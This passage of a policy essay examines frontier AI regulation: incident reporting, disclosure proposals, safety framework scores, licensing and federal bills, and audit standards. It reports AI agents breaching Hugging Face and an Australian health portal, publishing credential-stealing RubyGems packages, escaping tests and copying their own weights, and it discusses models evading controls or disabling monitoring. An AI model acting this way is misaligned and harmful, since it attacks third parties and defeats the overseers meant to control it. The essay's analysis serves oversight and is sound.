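The original proposal for the AI Act covered only AI systems, which put a model to a particular use. Lawmakers added duties for models after ChatGPT appeared but kept the definition of a serious incident they had written for systems. That definition covers incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits the Hugging Face breach, and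 "property" here seems to mean physical objects, so the Act, read literally, did not require a report.

The Commission has tried to fix this. Its guidelines treat "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model as serious incidents, such as a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. Herbosch infers from this example that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. This reading is sensible and fits the purpose of the duty, which is to tell regulators about dangers they can't see for themselves. But neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court, and neither explains how bad a breach must be to count as serious.

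Unreleased models pose a further problem because the Act mostly covers models on the EU market. OpenAI did not intend to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, during the incident. Herbosch thinks Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the Act. If the attack had involved only the internal model, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for staying silent.

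Two other incidents show how much may fall outside the duty. In May 2026 OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to the news outlet Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) adds that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Whether OpenAI failed to follow the rules, as Euractiv presents it, depends on the definition of a reportable incident. The packages caused no physical damage. To the extent that they only attempted theft, the company could also call the incident a near miss, and it is unclear whether the Act covers near misses.

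In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), in the magazine Information Age, reports that the Australian government didn't hear of the breach until September. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office. The fundamental-rights part of the definition refers to obligations under EU law, which would be hard to apply to Australian patients' data. One of Herbosch's proposals would extend reporting to internal models when an incident has a substantial impact within the EU. That could help with an incident like RubyGems if it affected enough European users. It would not cover the Australian breach, even though an agent that can break into one country's health portal can presumably break into another's.

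Herbosch also suggests rewarding companies that report. The Commission already does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, and it could also promise lighter enforcement to providers that report everything. Aviation regulators have long protected pilots who report their own mistakes. But a company could escape the consequences of a reckless experiment by reporting it promptly, so any such promise would need an exception for recklessness.

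### Disclosure about the research itself

In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a federal system that would show the government how AI research is changing before something goes wrong, whereas incident reports arrive afterward. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* copies the way American companies report to investors, with quarterly filings and extra ones after major events. The system would cover developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would report every quarter how far they had automated their own research, and file again within four business days of discovering a material change.

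The filings would rely on figures that an examiner can check against records, such as the share of computing power that AI systems use to do research on their own, and the share of their output that a person reviews. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first share rises from 30 to 60 per cent in one quarter while the second falls from 40 to 10 per cent. People would plainly be losing track of the work, even though no incident had occurred.

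A company could improve the second figure by paying someone to approve everything without checking it. ARI anticipates this and would require companies to report in each filing whether reviewers have the time and information to assess the work, and whether they can and do intervene. This is a better test but much harder to quantify. "Material change" could also cause the same kind of argument as "serious incident" unless the regulator defines it, and ARI leaves such details to later rules.

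The filings would be confidential, except for public summaries about safety, evaluation and oversight. Confidentiality gives up most of the benefit of outside criticism in exchange for more candid reports. This trade seems reasonable here, because a detailed account of how a company automates its research would also help its competitors automate theirs. ARI would penalise knowingly false statements but never a truthful disclosure by itself.

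No legislature has enacted this proposal, but California may adopt something like it. A state announcement from November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, recommends broader incident reporting and more transparency about automated AI research. SB 27 would go further and require monthly reports on computing power.

Lawmakers can also require notice before a large training run. The EU comes closest to this. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will meet it. The duty to notify on learning this matters because a large run can pass the threshold within days. A cluster of 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would pass 10^25 FLOP in about three days and 10^26 in 29 days. If the two weeks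 began only when the run passed the threshold, the notice could arrive after training had finished. But companies plan their computing power in advance, so they normally know before training starts that a run will pass the threshold.

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule, which would have required quarterly reports from companies planning to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP within the next six months. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the Biden order it was based on. SB 53 does not require companies to give advance notice of training runs.

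Advance notice of a training run gives a regulator time to prepare tests and to ask, before the new weights exist, whether the company can protect them. It doesn't give the regulator power to delay the run, and it misses dangerous research that uses little computing power. Still, it is one of the least burdensome duties a legislature could impose, because a company has to report little more than a date and an estimate it has already made.

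### How much do safety frameworks promise?

A duty to follow a published framework is only as strong as the framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, which the researchers adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0 per cent on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject and 100 per cent if it covered the subject in an exemplary way. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked all 780 scores.

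| | Median company | Best company | Best existing clause on every criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The researchers acknowledge that the low scores partly reflect a very demanding standard. The last column is more useful to lawmakers. A company that copied the best clause its competitors had already published on each subject would score 54 per cent, three times the median. A legislature could therefore ask for much more while requiring only what at least one company has already promised.

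Some gaps in the frameworks would make them harder to enforce in court. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating the maximum risk it would accept, and many left themselves free to decide later whether to pause development. An attorney general can't easily prove that a company broke a promise to "consider" a pause. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, so there might be no internal record to consult either.

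The study measures what companies promise rather than what they do, so a careless company with a long framework can outscore a careful one with a terse framework. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Companies wrote most of these documents before SB 53 took effect, so the scores are a baseline for judging the law, not a measure of its effect.

The study's account of xAI suggests that publishing a framework may not bind a developer. xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft framework, and in July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out. SB 53 now requires a large developer to give reasons when it materially changes a published framework, which would make dropping thresholds more embarrassing but would not prevent it.

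Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, but the researchers scored the company's older voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. One case is thin evidence, but a company that can be penalised for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. A law can counter this incentive by setting a minimum standard for the framework, as ARI proposes, instead of only listing the topics it must cover.

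### What is known about compliance

The public can't yet tell how well companies comply with SB 53, because their reports are confidential and Cal OES hasn't yet had to publish its first annual summary. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. But if Cal OES is right about the threshold, failing to report the breach was not a violation, and Bonta would have to find a different one, such as a broken commitment in OpenAI's framework or a misleading public statement.

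GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September, found that the public had learned of the 2026 incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies their agents had breached. Voluntary disclosure has limits. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate its agents, but only over 18 days in June and July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the problem. GovAI wants the law to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and to make developers keep the necessary data.

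Europe has done more with its powers, which became enforceable against these companies only in August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. These requests are a modest success for disclosure, because the regulator used partial information to demand more. However, the Commission still depends on what the companies tell it. The newsletter also describes an open letter to European leaders, which points out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about, for example, computing power and test results.

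### Paperwork or evidence?

A critic could conclude from all this that disclosure mainly produces paperwork. Companies write vague frameworks and file confidential summaries of assessments they designed themselves, and the reporting duty doesn't apply when agents attack another company. Even Governor Newsom, who signed SB 53, has said that it "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

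Defenders don't claim that SB 53 is sufficient. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* makes the fuller case for treating the law as a source of evidence. Companies have most of the expertise, so SB 53 lets them design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while the government checks their claims. The report adds that the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and that California still needs better information on serious incidents and a stronger system for testing models. (One of its writers has since joined Cal OES and another has joined Anthropic.)

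This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but it depends on the government checking companies' claims, which SB 53 gives officials few means to do. It also assumes that the reports contain the evidence lawmakers need. California moved quickly towards stricter rules in late 2026, seemingly following the predicted path from evidence to better law, but the Governor's recommendations came after dozens of incidents in which models escaped from tests or attacked outside systems, and the best-known of these fell outside SB 53's reporting duty. OpenAI, which once opposed state regulation of this kind, now wants the law strengthened, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

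The paperwork objection is therefore a stronger argument against the present definitions than against disclosure itself. Within months, the breach at Hugging Face changed what legislators were willing to consider, and they learned of it because Hugging Face noticed it and OpenAI chose to explain it. A duty to report every escape would have given officials the same kind of information without relying on either.

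## How would licensing or approval work?

Approval regulation, unlike a reporting duty, makes a company wait for permission. That permission can cover the whole company, a single training run, or the release or internal use of a model.

### What the permission covers

A company licence covers all of a developer's frontier work, much as an airline's operating certificate covers all its flights. Officials would examine the developer's security, staff and accident procedures, and repeat the examination every few years. The licence can cover small experiments that would never need their own permit, but it gives little assurance about any particular model. Officials might also hesitate to revoke it for anything short of a disaster, because doing so would shut down the whole laboratory.

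An official would issue a permit for a single training run before the model's weights exist, and therefore before anyone can steal them. The official could check the planned computing power and the data centre's security but couldn't yet test the model, so the developer would have to predict its abilities from smaller models. The permit could require the developer to pause at set points and test the partly trained model before continuing.

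Approval of a release is easier to run because the model is finished and can be tested. But it doesn't cover the months when the company uses the model internally before release.

Approval of internal use fits AI research most closely. For instance, a developer would need permission before letting a model write and launch training experiments. Because developers keep adjusting their models, the permit would have to specify which changes need a new application. This kind of approval would probably also burden developers the most, because their next model has to wait while officials review the application.

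### An application from filing to withdrawal

Suppose a statute bars developers from letting a new model start training runs until a federal agency approves. The application would state the permissions the developer wants, such as letting the model start runs of up to 10^23 FLOP without asking an employee. It would include all relevant test results (even the bad ones), a description of the monitoring software, and probably a safety case. Much of this is commercially sensitive. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the industry group NetChoice raised a similar worry about trade secrets when a June 2026 draft bill proposed compulsory audits. Drug companies also file trade secrets with their regulator, which must keep them confidential.

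How strongly a requirement to get approval before release binds developers depends on the agency's capacity to review applications, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). If five developers each filed six applications a year, and each application took one team of reviewers six weeks, the agency would need four teams to keep up. With two teams, the backlog would grow by about 13 applications a year. Lawmakers could use private assessors instead, but the institute suggests that with only about five frontier companies, government reviewers might be faster and more independent.

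The statute also has to set the standard for approval. A standard of "no unreasonable risk" would leave the agency, and later a judge, to decide almost everything. A narrower test would be whether the model can start a larger run than its permit allows or switch off its own monitoring.

The burden of proof determines the outcome when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often will be for frontier models. If a developer runs 1,000 test sessions and the model never gets around its controls, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. At that rate, a model running 10,000 similar sessions a day would get around its controls about 30 times a day. With this evidence, the developer would probably be denied approval if it had to prove the model safe, but it would get approval if the agency had to prove the model dangerous, because the agency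 would have no failure to point to.

If an agency misses its deadline, the law can either let the company go ahead or make it wait for approval. American drug law has used both rules. Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't object within a set period, normally 60 days. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete. Doctors abroad then linked the drug to severe birth defects, and Congress changed the law so that the FDA had to approve a drug before anyone could sell it. But a company can still start testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying, unless the FDA objects.

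An AI law could make a similar division. If the regulator doesn't respond, a request to extend a permit slightly might count as approved, while a request to give a model powers that no earlier model has had might count as refused. A developer would accept refusal by default more readily if it could ask a court to order the regulator to decide.

The procedure for withdrawing a permit needs to be fast and fair. The agency could suspend the permit immediately, give its reasons in writing and hold a hearing within days. If the developer uses the model internally, it would cut off the model's access and keep the model's logs for investigators. But by then the model may have written code or produced training data for a successor. The statute should specify whether suspending a model also suspends any models it helped build, because otherwise the developer could switch to the successor right away.

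### The step that transfers badly

Aviation, drug and nuclear regulators each use several kinds of permission. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft's design, the factory that builds it, each finished aircraft and the airline that flies it. The FDA reviews a drug before human trials and again before sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can license a reactor's construction and operation separately or together, and it stations its own inspectors at every nuclear power plant. In each industry the applicant has to make the case for safety.

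Most of this procedure could work for AI, but the standard for approval would be hard to apply. The FDA can compare patients who took a drug with patients who didn't, but officials have no comparable evidence for deciding when a frontier model has passed enough tests. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that supports compulsory outside checks, concedes that researchers "still can't say when we've tested enough to call a system safe".

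This difficulty is serious, but it is worse for some permits than for others. Officials approving a public release have to predict what millions of strangers will do with a model, whereas for internal use they can limit the model's permissions instead. They need much less proof to approve a model confined to small runs on an isolated cluster than one with access to the whole company network. Drug regulation also started with a cruder standard than it has now. Congress required evidence of safety in 1938 but didn't require evidence that a drug works until 1962.

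### From a 2023 paper to federal bills

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), Anderljung and colleagues discussed ways to make developers follow safety standards, including licensing and letting a supervisory body investigate and punish violations. They thought licences were justified only for the riskiest activities, and that requiring them for the models of the time might be excessive.

OpenAI was advocating licences for powerful models in the same period, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Federal politics then turned against regulation, but some senators kept proposing versions of licensing. In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* (2024), a Senate bill that would have put the office in the Commerce Department. The next year, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers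 above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before sale, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports. Neither bill became law.

By September 2026, Senate negotiators wanted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

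### Licensing without a licensing law

The executive branch had already begun deciding who could use new models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directed national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. It also told them to design a procedure through which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model qualified for the scheme (Reddy 2026, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). The government would get access to qualifying models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, but phone calls from technology leaders reportedly kept it from being signed, according to Lawfare.

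The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But on 12 June, ten days after it was signed, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. One was Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. A company that can't reliably tell which of its users are foreign can obey such a ban only by cutting everyone off. Anthropic was able to restore the models on 1 July, according to the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

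OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had really established involuntary preapproval. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning group with very different politics, made much the same case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Both are right about the effect, because a company that needs the government's goodwill to release a product is in roughly the position of a licence applicant who doesn't know the rules.

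The government finalised its framework in early August but reportedly declined to publish it, so the public can't see what standard applies, how long a review may take or how a developer can appeal. Many of the people building the models can't see this either, because most laboratory staff don't have security clearances, according to one complaint in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) treats the order as part of a wider pattern of governing by executive discretion instead of ordinary rulemaking.

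Officials acted within days, and few statutory procedures are that quick. But they focused on release. Vetting the first customers for GPT-5.6 could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach in July, which began in a test inside OpenAI.

Export controls could restrict research more than they did in June. American export law generally treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. A similar order could therefore bar a laboratory's own foreign researchers from working on a model, even if they were the people who understood its faults.

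### Three federal texts

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal proposals as they stood on 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
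| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lead sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Representative Lori Trahan |
| Status | Announced 3 December 2026 | Discussion draft | Revision of a bill introduced in July 2026 |
| Main control | Approval before release | Government safety standards, with power to block a release | Evaluations, with power to block but no binding federal standards |
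| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verifiers |

Of the three, only MONITOR has a full licensing system. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalise what the Trump administration already does. In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. If approval were required only for release, a company could still use an unapproved model for its own research unless other provisions prevented it.

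SAFE has no comparable licence, but it would reach further into research because its evaluators would test models before both internal and external use. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, could require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to stay within limits on capability growth.

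SAFE's main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. The commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but the sponsors' 19 November outline reserved this power for a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). An agency needs time to hire evaluators, but lawmakers could phase the duties in, starting with the handful of largest developers.

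FRONTIER has changed the most. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the original, H.R. 9925, on 23 July, and the House referred it to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It defined a frontier model by the 10^26 operations threshold and put developers in higher tiers based on their spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, as Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains. It licensed outside verifiers rather than developers. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block the release. The July bill would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, but the revision leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte hasn't formally joined the revised bill.

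### Anthropic's draft and its test for blocking a model

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the department would have to prove a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

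California uses similar numbers to decide what a developer must report. They are much harder to meet as a condition for stopping a model, mainly because the harm must also be "imminent". Suppose tests show that a model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, but nobody is known to be planning an attack. The harm is foreseeable, but a judge could easily find that it isn't imminent. If the developer published the weights and someone began planning an attack a year later, no court order could recall them.

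The judge would also start from a position that favours the developer. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Calvin also argued that the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model, because it was written to stop state courts and legislatures from suspending models over catastrophic risk.

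Evaluators would certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Cimino also suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems. Hashim says the draft has better provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research than the July FRONTIER bill.

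The draft is easier to understand after the events of June, because a company that lost two products to a sudden order has good reason to want a judge involved. But lawmakers could protect developers from arbitrary orders without making dangerous models so hard to stop. For example, the law could let the department suspend a model for ten days if it gives its reasons in writing, and require a court's approval for a longer suspension. The judge would weigh the harm of blocking the model against the harm of leaving it available, and would not need to find that a disaster was imminent.

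### Objections to licensing

Licensing may protect large companies from competition. If an application cost $20 million to prepare (an invented figure), it would take 2 per cent of a $1 billion research budget but 20 per cent of a $100 million one. OpenAI's early enthusiasm for licences added to the suspicion that they favour large companies. The sponsors of the July FRONTIER bill argued in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte) that tying coverage to substantial spending on research spares smaller innovators the paperwork. This works for a start-up far below the threshold, but a company about to cross it would still face a sudden cost that its established rivals can absorb. A regulator could charge such companies lower fees and help them with their first application. Vetting customers, as the government did for GPT-5.6, creates a different advantage,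 because the chosen firms get a better tool before their competitors do.

Regulators may also come to serve the industry they oversee, a problem known as regulatory capture. The FAA had delegated much of its certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition asked the Senate to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding standards, and to make independent audits compulsory. These changes would help, though officials who write standards can also be captured if they depend on companies for expertise or their next job.

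People who object that licensing invites capture tend to leave out the opposite danger, that officials can use their power to refuse permits against a company they dislike. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June practice an "arbitrary, post-hoc system". Published standards, written reasons and a quick appeal would limit both kinds of abuse, because an outsider could compare how the agency treated similar applications.

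Opponents of the June order complained most loudly that it would slow American developers in their race with China. Stratfor similarly warned that restricting releases could help Chinese rivals win. Delay has drawbacks for safety too, since a model that finds software flaws can help people repair them. But a 30-day review before release need not add much time, because it can happen while the company uses the model internally, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 for six months. That isn't possible when internal use itself needs approval, so the model can't do the research its developer built it for until the review ends. Supporters of that kind of approval have to argue that some delay is justified, or is even part of the purpose.

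Openly released models are the hardest case. Anyone can download the weights, adapt them and run them privately, which lets universities and small firms study a model without the developer's permission. It also means a regulator can't effectively withdraw its approval. If applicants had to prove that a model would stay safe after strangers had removed its safeguards, few highly capable models could pass, and licensing would amount to a ban on releasing them openly.

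A compute threshold would exempt most open models, and a regulator could judge a new model by how much risk it adds beyond that of models already available for download. For models above the threshold, approval could come in stages. The developer would first offer the model through its own servers, where the developer can watch for misuse and cut off access, and could publish the weights after some months without serious trouble. Researchers would get the model later than they do now, but officials could still change their minds before the weights are published.

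## How do standards and outside auditors make a duty checkable?

Permits, safety frameworks and quarterly reports are useful only if someone compares what the developer did with what it should have done. This comparison requires a written method and a person who doesn't answer to the developer. Legislators rarely know enough to write the method, and regulators rarely have the staff to apply it, so most proposals split the work. Legislators set an aim in the statute, a standards body or an agency writes the method, an independent verifier applies it, and the regulator acts on the result.

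### Protecting the weights, step by step

The EU AI Act covers the theft of a model's weights under a broad duty. The provider of a model with systemic risk must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Nobody can check whether protection is "adequate" without first deciding which thieves the company has to stop. Defences against a foreign intelligence service cost far more than defences against a lone criminal or a bribed employee. Because the public shares the risk, how much to spend is a political choice as much as a technical one, and legislators should make it in the statute. For example, they could require developers to protect unreleased weights against criminal groups and their own staff.

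A standards body then turns this aim into things an inspector can look for. Much of the preparatory work is in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research organisation RAND. It lists 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and describes five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger attacker. A standard meant to stop criminals and insiders might require the company to register and encrypt every copy of the weights, restrict who can read them, and limit how much data can leave the computing cluster without a person's approval.

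If the last of these requirements limits unapproved transfers to one gigabyte an hour, a thief needs 83 days to get out a whole model with a trillion weights, which fills 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. That gives the company a fair chance of noticing.

The verifier compares the register with what is on the servers and checks a random sample of staff accounts. If one account in 20 has access it shouldn't, a sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such account. The verifier should also hire professional intruders to try to steal a dummy file of the same size, because records can't reveal a weakness that nobody at the company has noticed.

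Suppose the intruders get 300 gigabytes out before anyone reacts. The regulator can act on this only if the verifier's report goes to it as well as to the company. The regulator then gives the company 30 days to close the gap, sends the verifier back to try again, and seeks a penalty if the second attempt succeeds too. It also describes the break-in to the standards body, without naming the company, so that the next edition of the standard covers it.

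### How much force a standard has

A standard can bind a company tightly or barely at all, depending on how the statute uses it.

Lawmakers can make the standard compulsory. A company that leaves one copy of the weights unencrypted then breaks the law, even if it protects that copy in some better way. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) gives the example of a 2024 Chinese draft standard for licensing AI models, which required a model to answer a set percentage of questions from a standard question bank "correctly". Such a rule is easy to enforce, but it has the same weakness as the fixed list of 500 biology questions.

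A statute can instead presume that a company complies with the law if it follows the standard. The regulator then has to show that the company still broke the law, while a company that doesn't follow the standard has to prove that its own method works. Companies can still use better methods, but whoever writes the standard gains a lot of power. Hadfield points out that the EU AI Act relies heavily on private, industry-led standards bodies, and calls this a "democratic deficit" because private parties decide how much risk is acceptable.

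The loosest way to use a standard is as evidence of reasonable care. After a theft, a court can use the standard to help decide whether the company took sensible precautions. Following common practice isn't always enough. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to pick up the weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Under a 2018 Ohio statute, however, a business has a defence against some lawsuits over a data breach if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework.

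For weights, a mix of compulsory rules and a presumption seems best. The register and the encryption are basic enough to make compulsory, and the presumption could cover the other measures, where methods are still improving.

### Europe's Code and America's CAISI

The EU's Code of Practice carries slightly less legal force than a presumption of compliance. The AI Act grants that presumption only to providers that follow harmonised standards, which Europe's official standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Until such a standard exists for general-purpose AI models, a provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate that it complies. A provider that doesn't rely on the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The Commission accepted the Code as adequate in August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter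 on safety and security.

On theft, the Code requires each company to state which attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include insiders and non-government outsiders. The Code then sets out measures, including a register of where the weights are stored, and lets a company substitute others that achieve the same objective. A voluntary document thus spells out what "adequate" means, and the Commission can now enforce the underlying duty with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

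The Code also asks for independent outside evaluators when a company tests a model for systemic risks. The company picks them, and it can skip them if its model is about as safe as one that has already passed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it lets a shortage of evaluators lower the standard.

The United States has no equivalent. The Commerce Department's testing office, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency known for voluntary standards. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and publishes guidance that companies are not legally required to follow. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let CAISI set binding requirements.

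ARI would have a federal regulator set standards, with CAISI as one technical adviser. The regulator would update minimum standards on a fixed cycle, drawing on companies' published commitments, independent research and findings from earlier examinations. It could relax a technical requirement if the science improved, but it could never let safety margins fall below those of the previous cycle. If one developer demonstrated a stronger protection, the regulator could require it of everyone.

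This would stop companies from backsliding and let the best of them raise the minimum. But a company that knows its best practice may become compulsory has a reason to keep it quiet, unless it expects the new rule to cost its rivals more. So the regulator would have to learn about good practice from inspections as well as from what companies publish.

ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks the administration to publish its framework for reviewing models before release, so that members of Congress can see it while they write their own rules. Outside auditors need the framework even more than Congress does, because they can't check a model against a standard they can't see.

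### Who hires the auditor?

The main proposals give very different answers.

| Design | Status in December 2026 | Who chooses the verifier | Who pays | When the checks happen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | Every year |
| White House accord | Voluntary | The developer | The developer | No date for finishing |
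| California's AB 1 | Bill, introduced 7 December 2026 | The state | Unclear from the sponsor's summary | Continuously, inside the company |
| ARI's plan | Proposal | The government examines first; later the developer picks one verifier and the government another | Developers, through a fund that the regulator runs | At critical points in development and use, or for cause |
| Hadfield's regulatory markets | Proposal | The developer, from a list of licensed firms | The developer | As each licensed firm requires |

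Illinois's law is the first state statute to require independent audits of large frontier developers. It puts the duty on the developer, which presumably hires and pays the auditor, as a listed company does. The value of such an audit depends on what the auditor may see and who receives the report. California's vetoed SB 1047 handled both well. It would have given auditors access to unredacted materials, required the developer to publish a redacted report, and let the attorney general request the full one.

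A legal duty to get an audit doesn't guarantee that companies will get one. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Many of the others may have had no duty to publish, since the law gives employers wide discretion over whether their software is covered. Illinois's thresholds for revenue and computing power give companies much less discretion.

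The White House accord of 29 September has no legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of protection: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

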